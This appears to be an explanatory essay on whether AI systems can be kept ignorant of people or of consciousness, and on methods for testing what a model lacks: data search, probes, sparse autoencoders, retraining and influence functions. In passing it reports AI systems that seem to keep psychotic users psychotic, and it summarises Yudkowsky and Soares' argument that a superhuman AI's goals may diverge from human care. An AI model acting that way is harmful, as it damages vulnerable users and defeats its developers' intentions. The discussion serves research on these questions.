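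The tasks themselves also contain information about people. A transit problem, for example, is about moving people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. Scientific data carries more. Its numbers are in base ten, probably because people have ten fingers, and many of its units suit objects a person can lift or distances a person can walk. Computer code contains English comments and variable names like "user_age". A system capable of finding new laws of physics might be able to infer a good deal about people from this, as language models have pieced together other facts from scattered hints.

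Even if a STEM system inferred little about people, it might not stay ignorant. Marosi and Antal's chess models quickly picked up a withheld skill once they had examples, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing facts when a prompt supplied them. A STEM system might likewise learn about its users from their messages. The comparison is loose, though, because the chess models had already learned closely related skills. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a model trained only on physics would learn to persuade people.

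Kumar and Garrabrant conclude, without claiming that their case is decisive, that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should choose early. To avoid modeling people, they suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Developers of the leading language models do train them on human text.

### Would a machine arrive at the concept anyway?

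The safety researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives another reason to doubt that an AI would stay ignorant. It holds that most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary captures nearly everything that matters at a distance. If so, people and machines should tend to use the same summaries as their concepts. The summary for gas in a tank is mostly its temperature and pressure. A driver who sees a woman crossing the road needs to know her position, speed and direction, but nothing about her individual cells.

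One way to state this uses two distant parts of the world, X and Y, and a summary A:

P(X, Y | A) ≈ P(X | A) · P(Y | A)

In words, someone who already has A learns almost nothing more about Y by examining X.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it learned without human examples. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on its representations and found many concepts that human players use. However, the rules of chess leave players less room to differ in the concepts they form than the world does. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that as image models and language models improve, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. But both kinds of model learn from things that people made, so some of the agreement may come from what people choose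 to photograph and write about.

Other evidence points to lasting differences. Gideoni and colleagues found that image and text models sometimes disagree about which things are similar. In Loyola and colleagues' tests, text-only models' representations of colours matched human vision only weakly. The network that Xu and colleagues trained without faces placed faces closer to bowling pins than an ordinary network did, so the concept of a face depended partly on having faces in the training data.

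Similar concepts would not guarantee similar reactions either. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) warns that people are used to dealing with others who share their built-in tendencies, such as cooing over babies, and can't assume a chatbot has them too.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which learners with similar data about the same things develop overlapping concepts. It doesn't show that a system would develop the concept of a person from physics problems alone. If the hypothesis did hold that strongly, keeping a capable system ignorant of people would require removing people and most of what they affect from its data.

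### Knowing about people and caring about them

Wentworth's hypothesis can also support optimism. If AI systems naturally acquire the concept of a human being, developers may only have to get them to care about human beings. A commenter on *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?*, an online post about making AI safe through its training data, suggests that human text gives developers a head start. The commenter writes that powerful AIs trained on observations of the physical world would have been "more amoral and dangerous".

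Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, respond to this hope in *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce just the first act of *Hamlet*, with their typing errors corrected, rather than the complete works of Shakespeare. The odds are astronomically better but still hopeless.

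An AI can learn many facts about the word "kindness" because they help it predict text. They argue that what the AI pursues results from a complicated mix of forces in training, and may be only faintly connected to kindness. As an example of strange, unintended behaviour, they mention AI systems that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. Such a system might be better at this because it can infer what the person believes.

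The comparison with monkeys is imperfect because monkeys type at random, whereas developers repeatedly adjust a model towards behaviour they want. Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about well-behaved AI suggests that training text can influence a model's choices as well as its knowledge. But the experiment used small models, while Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems far more capable than their developers. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would be good enough for such a system to care in roughly the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that very little deviation would be acceptable.

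However, this reply is not an argument for keeping an AI ignorant. An AI needs the concept of a human being to care about people as people, even though having the concept doesn't guarantee that it will. Without the concept, it could at best follow rules that happen to protect people.

### A test that withholds talk of consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner want to keep an AI ignorant for the opposite reason, hoping that it will overcome its ignorance. *Is Anyone Home?* (Scientific American, 2017) sets out their AI Consciousness Test. They use "consciousness" to mean having experiences that feel like something, such as the smell of morning coffee.

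They start from the observation that nearly all adults easily understand stories in which two minds swap bodies or a mind survives death. They think that people understand these stories because they know from the inside what it is like to be conscious, and that a being with no experience would find them very hard to grasp. The test therefore examines an AI at increasingly demanding levels:

1. The examiners ask whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self.
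2. They see how it handles ideas such as body-swapping, ghosts and reincarnation.
3. They ask it to discuss philosophical problems about consciousness.
4. They watch whether it invents and uses such an idea without human help.

A chatbot trained on the web could pass the first three levels by reworking what people have written. So Schneider and Turner require developers to keep the AI in a "box", without access to the internet or to information about consciousness and the brain. They regard a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but they don't count failure as evidence against it, since babies and animals would fail too. The box requirement fits Schneider's more recent view, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, that chatbots such as ChatGPT are not conscious. She does consider some other existing systems serious contenders.

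### What a pass would prove

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, find the test ingenious but doubt that it could convince the people it is for. The first difficulty they describe is a practical one. The examiners have to find an "epistemic sweet spot", where the AI knows enough to converse but too little to fake an answer. It should be able to discuss a film about two people swapping jobs but be visibly confused by one about two people swapping bodies. One of Schneider's sample questions is whether the AI could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To understand this, the AI needs the idea of survival and probably its opposite. To answer as a conscious being might, it also needs words for fear or sadness.

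For the sake of argument, they assume that the examiners can find this spot. Their main objection is that a pass would still not settle the matter:

1. People want such a test because they suspect that a machine can talk convincingly about consciousness without having any.
2. Suppose a boxed AI passes. One explanation is that it is conscious.
3. There must also be a mechanical explanation of how it produced each answer. For example, it may have associated deletion with death and death with sadness, and then answered that deletion would make it sad.
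4. In a human being, the mechanical explanation presumably describes the same processes that make the person conscious, so the two explanations don't compete. Anyone who had the original suspicion about machines has no reason to assume the same of the AI.

They call this the *audience problem*. People who already trust a machine's outward behaviour do not need the test, and most people who distrust it should still distrust it after the machine passes. Bishop (2018) belongs to the second group. In *Is Anyone Home?*, an early commentary on the test, he doubts that computation can produce consciousness at all.

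The objection seems right about the test's strongest claim, but passing the test could still change some people's minds. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest examining how the AI produced its answers. Relying on simple word associations would count against the AI for some theorists, while using a process resembling human introspection could count in its favour.

### Too little language or too many hints

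*Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) describes a dilemma in choosing how much to limit an AI's training data. An AI denied much of philosophy, science and literature may never acquire the vocabulary needed for the consciousness test. If it does acquire the vocabulary, the statistics of ordinary language may already contain the idea of consciousness, so it would not be surprising if a language model passed.

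Rathi and Radford's medical experiments suggest that a filter can remove a subject without ruining a model's language. But medicine is mostly confined to recognisable passages, whereas talk about inner experience is almost everywhere, including in novels, which consist largely of people wondering, remembering and pretending. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) considers removing every mention of subjective experience, thinking, understanding and perception, and concludes that what remained would hardly be human knowledge. It also suggests testing WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, because its data is more factual. That would be a poor way to keep talk about experience out of the training data, since Wikipedia has articles on consciousness, pain and the soul.

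A lighter filter would leave more hints, but hints may teach only part of an idea. The chess models trained on games without check learned only part of the rule. So there is probably a middle range in which a model has enough language to answer questions but only a partial idea of consciousness from its data. Examiners would then need to measure how much of a good answer the remaining text could explain.

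A plan posted online in 2026, *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, proposes running the experiment on a language model with about a trillion parameters. It estimates that the computing would cost between $3 million and $30 million. It also calls for an independent tester to try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter, and for publishing both the filtered text and everything the filter removed.

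One aim of these proposals is to explain a result in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which describes models that claimed to have experiences more often when researchers suppressed internal features linked to deception. The models may be conscious and register their usual denials as lies. Or they may have learned from human writing that anything able to write says it is conscious, and so treat a denial as false. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favours an explanation of the second kind, in which models draw on people's descriptions of themselves without registering this as pretence. A model trained without such descriptions might help researchers decide between the two explanations.

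The puzzle may not extend to all models. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) reports that open models with up to 70 billion parameters consistently denied being sentient in response to about 50 questions on consciousness and subjective experience. Kaiser and Enderby also checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity and found no reliable evidence that the models believed otherwise.

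Commenters on the plan raised the dilemma again. One argued that a thoroughly filtered model won't understand the questions, and that questioning any other model will only show what the filter missed. Another, who is working on a smaller version of the project, would avoid the word "consciousness" and look for odd intuitions that people have about experience, such as the idea that one person's red might look like another's green. That project aims for models with around eight billion parameters. It does not seem to have published results yet, and making the filter reliable has been difficult.

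The most useful suggestion in the discussion is to train a second model as a control, with a different idea removed, such as love. If both models reconstructed their missing ideas about equally well, the result would be more informative about how models fill gaps than about consciousness. If consciousness were easier to reconstruct, that might be because ordinary text contains more hints about it, so the two filters would also have to leave similar amounts of indirect evidence. There is also no human baseline, because nobody has raised a child without any talk of thoughts and feelings.

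*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) would avoid most of the leakage by using almost no human text. Researchers would build simple virtual worlds whose inhabitants start without a language or a concept of self, and observe whether they develop structures relevant to consciousness, perhaps even a word for it. The paper takes no position on whether the inhabitants would have experiences. Researchers would still have to translate any word for consciousness, which raises Davidson's problem of working out meanings and beliefs together. For example, a word the inhabitants use when their sensors fail could mean either "my experience" or "broken camera".

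## How to find out what a model is missing

Developers have to find out what a model is missing if they want to keep it ignorant of a subject or close a gap in its knowledge. They can start by searching the training data, which costs far less than training a model. They can then question the model, examine its representations and, if they can afford it, train another model on data that leaves out the subject.

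### Searching the training data

A search program can count a phrase in a collection far too large for anyone to read. It can list every position in the text and sort the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all the places where "wheelchair ramp" begins next to one another. Even in a trillion words, the program can then find the first and last of them in under a hundred steps.

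The absence of a phrase from the pretraining data does not show that a model lacks material on the subject, or even that it was never trained on the phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens used for pretraining. But the Pile contains depictions of machines that speak, so a model trained on it has plenty of material on the subject. The phrase is also common in the text developers use for fine-tuning, which a search of the pretraining data would not cover.

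Searching for people is harder, because most sentences about people don't contain the word "person". They mention Mary, the driver, or "she". Other sentences contain a word like "hands" but are about something else, such as a clock. A careful investigator would search for names, pronouns, jobs and body parts, then read a random sample of the passages the search missed. If people keep turning up in that sample, the word list is too short.

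Counting how often facts appear in the training data can also show whether a test is fair. *Under the Influence* tested a model on 7,731 facts, each linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, in which the two names appeared together often enough to support the fact (about ten times) in only 601 cases. It got 3.6% of all the facts right, but 18.8% of those 601. Missing data therefore explains many of the failures, though the model also failed to learn most of the facts that the data supported. The paper cites work by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled some facts without any matching passage, perhaps by guessing a typical answer or by transferring what they had learned from related facts.

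### Questions, surprise and invented answers

The next step is to test the model with questions on a single subject. It takes many questions to detect guessing, because a model that guesses among four answers can score well above or below 25% on a short test. With 1,200 questions, roughly the number in O'Brien and colleagues' test of dangerous biology, about 95% of guessed scores fall between 22.5% and 27.5%. With 50 questions, the range is 13% to 37%. A test that covers several subjects, as EWoK does, needs a separate score for each.

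An investigator can measure a model's surprise without asking it questions, by comparing the probabilities that it and another model assign to text on a subject. Researchers did this with text about events after talkie's cutoff. A common measure of surprise is *perplexity*, which is 8 if the model gives each token a probability of one in eight on average.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) used perplexity to check whether their data filter had worked. They wanted to know whether a language model could discover zero, so they removed digits and mathematical symbols from a collection of web text. They trained one model on the filtered text and a matched control on the same amount of unfiltered text. The filtered model's perplexity on arithmetic problems was far higher, which confirmed that it had little experience with expressions like "3+4=7".

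The model may still have learned something about numbers. The researchers had converted most numbers into words to avoid discarding too much text, so "100%" became "one hundred percent", and the model could learn from sentences about three apples or an empty purse. High surprise can mean that a model lacks a concept, or only that it lacks the notation for it.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with knowledge it lacks. Talkie and the models trained without medicine often produced confident, fluent nonsense about things missing from their data, and a reader who doesn't know the subject could believe it. One safeguard is to include questions about things that don't exist. If a model describes an invented disease as readily as a real one, its fluency is poor evidence that it knows about the real one.

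Another method is to let the model decline to answer and count how often it does. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text in which placeholders had replaced the names of people, places and other things. They then gave these models and matched controls questions along with passages found by a search program. On one set of questions, the models trained without names declined 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the controls, and were also more accurate (44.9% compared with 35.7%). Pretraining can therefore affect whether a model declines to answer or invents an answer when it lacks knowledge.

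### Probes and the labels they learn from

A probe can find information that never appears in a model's answers, but it can also mislead. Suppose each representation has 1,000 numbers, and a researcher labels 600 photographs "person" or "no person" by tossing a coin. A simple probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, because it has more weights to adjust than examples to fit. A probe therefore has to be judged by its score on new photographs.

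Even a high score on new photographs doesn't prove that the model has a concept of a person, because the probe may have learned that concept from its labelled examples. The model's representation may preserve the outlines and colours in a photograph, as an untrained network's does to some extent, and the probe can then learn from the labels which outlines belong to people.

A probe may also learn something simpler than its designers intended. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes a search for a direction in a model's numbers that separates claims to be conscious from denials. The researchers used 2,472 labelled texts to find the direction and another 624 to test it. Their example of a denial contains the words "As a large language model I am not sentient". If many of the denials share this stock phrase, a probe could do well on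 the test texts just by detecting it.

The researchers also added the direction to the model's activations and measured how its answers about itself changed. This tests whether the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy cannot show.

Four controls help to separate what the model learned from what the probe learned:

- Training the same probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much it can achieve without the model's training.
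- Training it on shuffled labels, as Abdou and colleagues did with colours, shows how well it can do when there is nothing to find.
- Reducing the number of labels shows how much help it needs. If ten labelled people are enough, the model had probably already grouped people together. If it takes thousands, the probe may be learning the category itself.
- Training it on adults and testing it on infants or people in wheelchairs shows whether it has found people in general or only one familiar kind.

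A low score is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form that a simple probe can't use. A larger probe might find it but can also learn more from its own training examples, as the classifier in Xu and colleagues' face experiment may have done.

### Sparse autoencoders and comparisons between models

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for structure in a model's representations without labels. It is a small network that turns each representation h into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

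f = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = V·f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is small when the rebuilt representation ĥ is close to the original h. The second penalises large entries in f, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few active entries. Researchers call each entry a *feature*. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "hunger" or "faces".

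A single autoencoder feature that responds to people of all kinds is better evidence than a successful probe, because researchers train the autoencoder without labeling which inputs show people. Calling it a "person" feature is still the researchers' interpretation. A feature that responds to twenty photographs of people may be responding to their clothes, which the researchers could check with pictures of coats on hangers. They should also repeat the analysis on an untrained network, since an autoencoder may find groups that are already obvious in the inputs.

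Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. The autoencoder learns only from the inputs that researchers run through the model, so it may have no feature for infants if few of those inputs mention them. If it has few features, it may also use one feature for both a rare kind of thing and a common one. The plan for *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness* includes a search for a consciousness feature. If that search failed, the researchers would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model lacked the concept.

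Researchers can also compare a model with one that has no gap. They give both models the same 100 pictures, calculate the similarity of every pair in each model, and correlate the two lists of 4,950 similarities. If only five of the pictures show people, ten pairs compare one person with another, and 475 compare a person with something else. The two models could disagree completely about which people look alike, and this would barely change the overall correlation. Researchers therefore need a separate score for the pairs that involve people, like the one Xu and colleagues calculated for faces and bowling pins.

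### Removing the subject and training again

Searching the data and examining representations can suggest that missing examples caused a failure, but testing this requires a second training run. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clear test on programs that reconstruct what a person is looking at from fMRI scans, which track changes in blood flow in the brain. Each person scanned had looked at 9,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures.

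For one person, 1,934 of the training pictures contained animals. The researchers trained one decoder on all the pictures, a second without the animal pictures, and a third without 1,934 randomly chosen pictures of other things. They used an object detector to check whether the reconstructed test pictures contained the right animal, or any animal. The last two columns show how often a reconstruction was closer to its original than to another reconstruction, as measured by an image network. Guessing would score 50%.

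| Training pictures | Right animal | Any animal | Closer to the original: animal pictures | Closer to the original: other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 | 46.2% | 74.8% | 88.2% | 96.5% |
| 1,934 others removed | 45.6% | 76.7% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| 1,934 animal pictures removed | 1.5% | 5.4% | 72.7% | 96.1% |

The smaller amount of data can't explain the failure, because removing the same number of other pictures barely hurt performance. A general score can hide a gap, as the fourth column shows. A decoder that almost never produced an animal still scored 72.7% on animal pictures, presumably because it got the grass, the sky or the general layout right.

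This control covers one person, one decoder and one subject. In a wider comparison of four people and twelve subjects, the same type of decoder reproduced the right object 44.3% of the time when its training data included the subject and 9.6% when it didn't. A newer decoder's rate fell only from 49.5% to 31.2%, so the size of the drop depends on the decoder's design.

The decoders also contained ready-made image networks that had been trained on animals. The decoders lacked only the connection between animals and the scanned person's brain activity. The adapter in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, which joined two networks that could each handle zebras, failed in much the same way.

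The researchers could not build the same control for people. For this person, 4,636 of the 9,000 pictures contained someone, so the control would have required removing 4,636 pictures without people, and there were only 4,364. A looser control would be a random selection of 4,364 pictures, which would match the size of the people-free set and still include about 2,250 with people. But that selection would also have lost about half the pictures of people, so comparing the two sets would probably understate the effect of removing them all.

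In an earlier experiment, removing a category of object from the training pictures had almost no effect. Piskovskyi, Chimisso and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability analysis of deep learning predictions of human brain responses*, trained models on the reverse task, predicting brain activity from a picture. They removed cats, dogs, mobile phones or televisions and compared each model with one trained on the same number of pictures, including the removed category. On pictures of cats, the better of their two models had an average error of 0.484 without cats in training and 0.482 with them.

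The two results are compatible. The sets that kept the object contained fewer than 300 pictures of it, and a model trained without cats still had dogs to learn from. The error was also averaged over many points in the brain, most of which may respond to a cat much as they do to a dog. Kim and colleagues likewise found that models predicting brain activity from pictures lost much less than decoders did. They attribute this to the input image network, which already represented animals before it was combined with any scans.

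Their test of these models raises the same difficulty as a probe. They judged each predicted brain scan by using a decoder to turn it back into a picture. They chose a decoder trained on data that included animals, because one trained without them would have failed even if the prediction was good. But a decoder that has learned about animals may extract more from a prediction than another program could.

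So they also used the predicted scans as training data for a decoder that had no real scans of animals. Its score for the right animal rose from 1.5% to 27.0%. When the predictions came from a model built on an untrained image network, the score reached only 2.8%. The pretrained image network had therefore supplied most of the useful information.

### Tracing answers back to the training data

If a model gives a surprisingly good answer about a subject missing from its training data, an investigator will want to know which training examples the answer came from. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, then repeat this for every other example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

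For any piece of text, the program can calculate a *gradient*, a list that gives the effect of a small change in each of the model's numbers on its error. The influence of training example z on answer a is then

influence = g(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

where g(a) and g(z) are the gradients and H describes how the training error curves as the model's numbers change together. Leaving out H, an example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.8 for an answer with gradient (1, 0), and an example with gradient (0, 1) has a score of 0. Training on the first example would also improve the answer, while training on the second would make no difference to it.

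H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the model would reduce the error, which is rarely true. And it measures the effect of one example at a time, although a model may learn something from many examples together that it couldn't learn from any one of them.

*Under the Influence* tested whether the method finds the right examples. The researchers trained one model on the full data and another on the same data minus every sentence they could detect that had a particular grammatical pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences probably explain the first model's success on these items, so a good method should rank them near the top.

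For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search achieved 100%. For facts about the world, the best success rates were 35% with openly licensed text and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other high-ranked examples were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The results for facts were harder to use. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that one version of the method ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

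The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once. They also searched a sample of five million sentences plus the removed ones, which is easier than searching a whole collection. The method is therefore better at suggesting passages to read than at proving where an answer came from. It could be particularly useful for finding passages that slip through a word filter, because a search for the same words would miss them.

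### A language model trained without people

Researchers could combine these methods in a direct experiment by training a language model on text without people and testing what it lacks, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest attempt is Cohen and colleagues' work on names, which used models with 135 million to three billion parameters.

The researchers' program replaced each name with a placeholder such as PERSON184 and used the same placeholder whenever that name recurred in the document. In a check of 50 documents, it caught about 87% of names. The models could answer almost no factual questions from memory. But descriptions such as "the 44th President" still identified people. The researchers also kept "he" and "she" because they considered pronouns basic to language.

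Replacing names with labels hides who did something but leaves plenty of evidence about people. The text can still describe how PERSON184 was born, married, lost a job and sued PERSON185. From this, a model can learn what people do and what upsets them, as a reader can from a novel about strangers.

A stricter filter would also have to remove pronouns, jobs, family relations and parts of the human body. It would then have to remove activities such as promising, paying and mourning, followed by letters, dialogue and instructions, which imply a writer and a reader. David Chalmers asks in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) whether a model could describe consciousness without training on "anything in the vicinity". Removing everything in the vicinity of human beings would remove most of what anyone has written and leave mostly text about subjects such as minerals, stars, plants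 and mathematics.

Removing single words would keep more text than removing whole documents, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine. But a model could still learn from the blanks. In "the rock that ___ found melts at 700 degrees", the blank shows that something finds rocks. Rewriting the sentence as "the rock melts at 700 degrees" avoids this. For a whole training set, another language model would have to do the rewriting, and its own training on text about people could leave traces of them in the result.

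Zeng and colleagues kept 45.1% of their documents after removing digits and symbols, and they kept that many only because they had first converted so many numbers into words. A filter for text about people would probably leave much less. Checking it would also be slow. The researcher working on a smaller version of the consciousness proposal had spent about a month on his filters because he didn't want to publish a positive result and then have someone find passages he had missed.

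It would be sensible to train a series of models, each with a stricter filter than the last, and compare each one with several controls:

- A model trained on the same documents before the filter, cut to the same total length, would show the effect of the missing people. Because its documents are about the same minerals and stars, it is a closer match than a model trained on ordinary web text.
- A model trained on text with as many random words removed would show how much damage comes from broken sentences. Cohen and colleagues used controls of this kind, and found that random damage did not produce the benefits they got from removing names.
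- A model trained without another broad subject, such as animals, would show whether people are unusually hard to reconstruct. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, models had no trouble with other digits withheld in the same way, so their failure with zero was not just a general weakness with missing digits.

The researchers would need to train each model more than once, since a single run can do well or badly by chance.

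A thoroughly filtered model would not understand a question about a woman or a doctor, so the researchers could introduce people under an invented name, as *Latent Taxonomies* did with invented things. They might tell the model that a "dax" walks on two legs, makes tools and talks to other daxes, and test whether it assigns a high probability to a dax needing water or looking for a lost object in the place the dax last saw it. The five abilities would need separate tests, and some of these would have to rely on descriptions because the model has no pictures.

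The model would probably fail many of these tests at first. Zeng and colleagues' models, trained on 10,000 sums without zero, could not solve sums that included it, whether or not they had been pretrained on language. The models improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those pretrained on language needed about half as many. The people-free model might also be close to learning a concept it doesn't yet have, so the researchers should measure how many examples it needs to learn each ability.

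Researchers could teach one copy of the model facts about people, and a second copy equally regular facts about an invented creature that behaves differently from people. For example, the creature might search for lost objects only where it has never been. If the model learned the facts about people much faster than those about the creature, and an untrained model learned both equally fast, text about the rest of the world would have taught the original model something about people.
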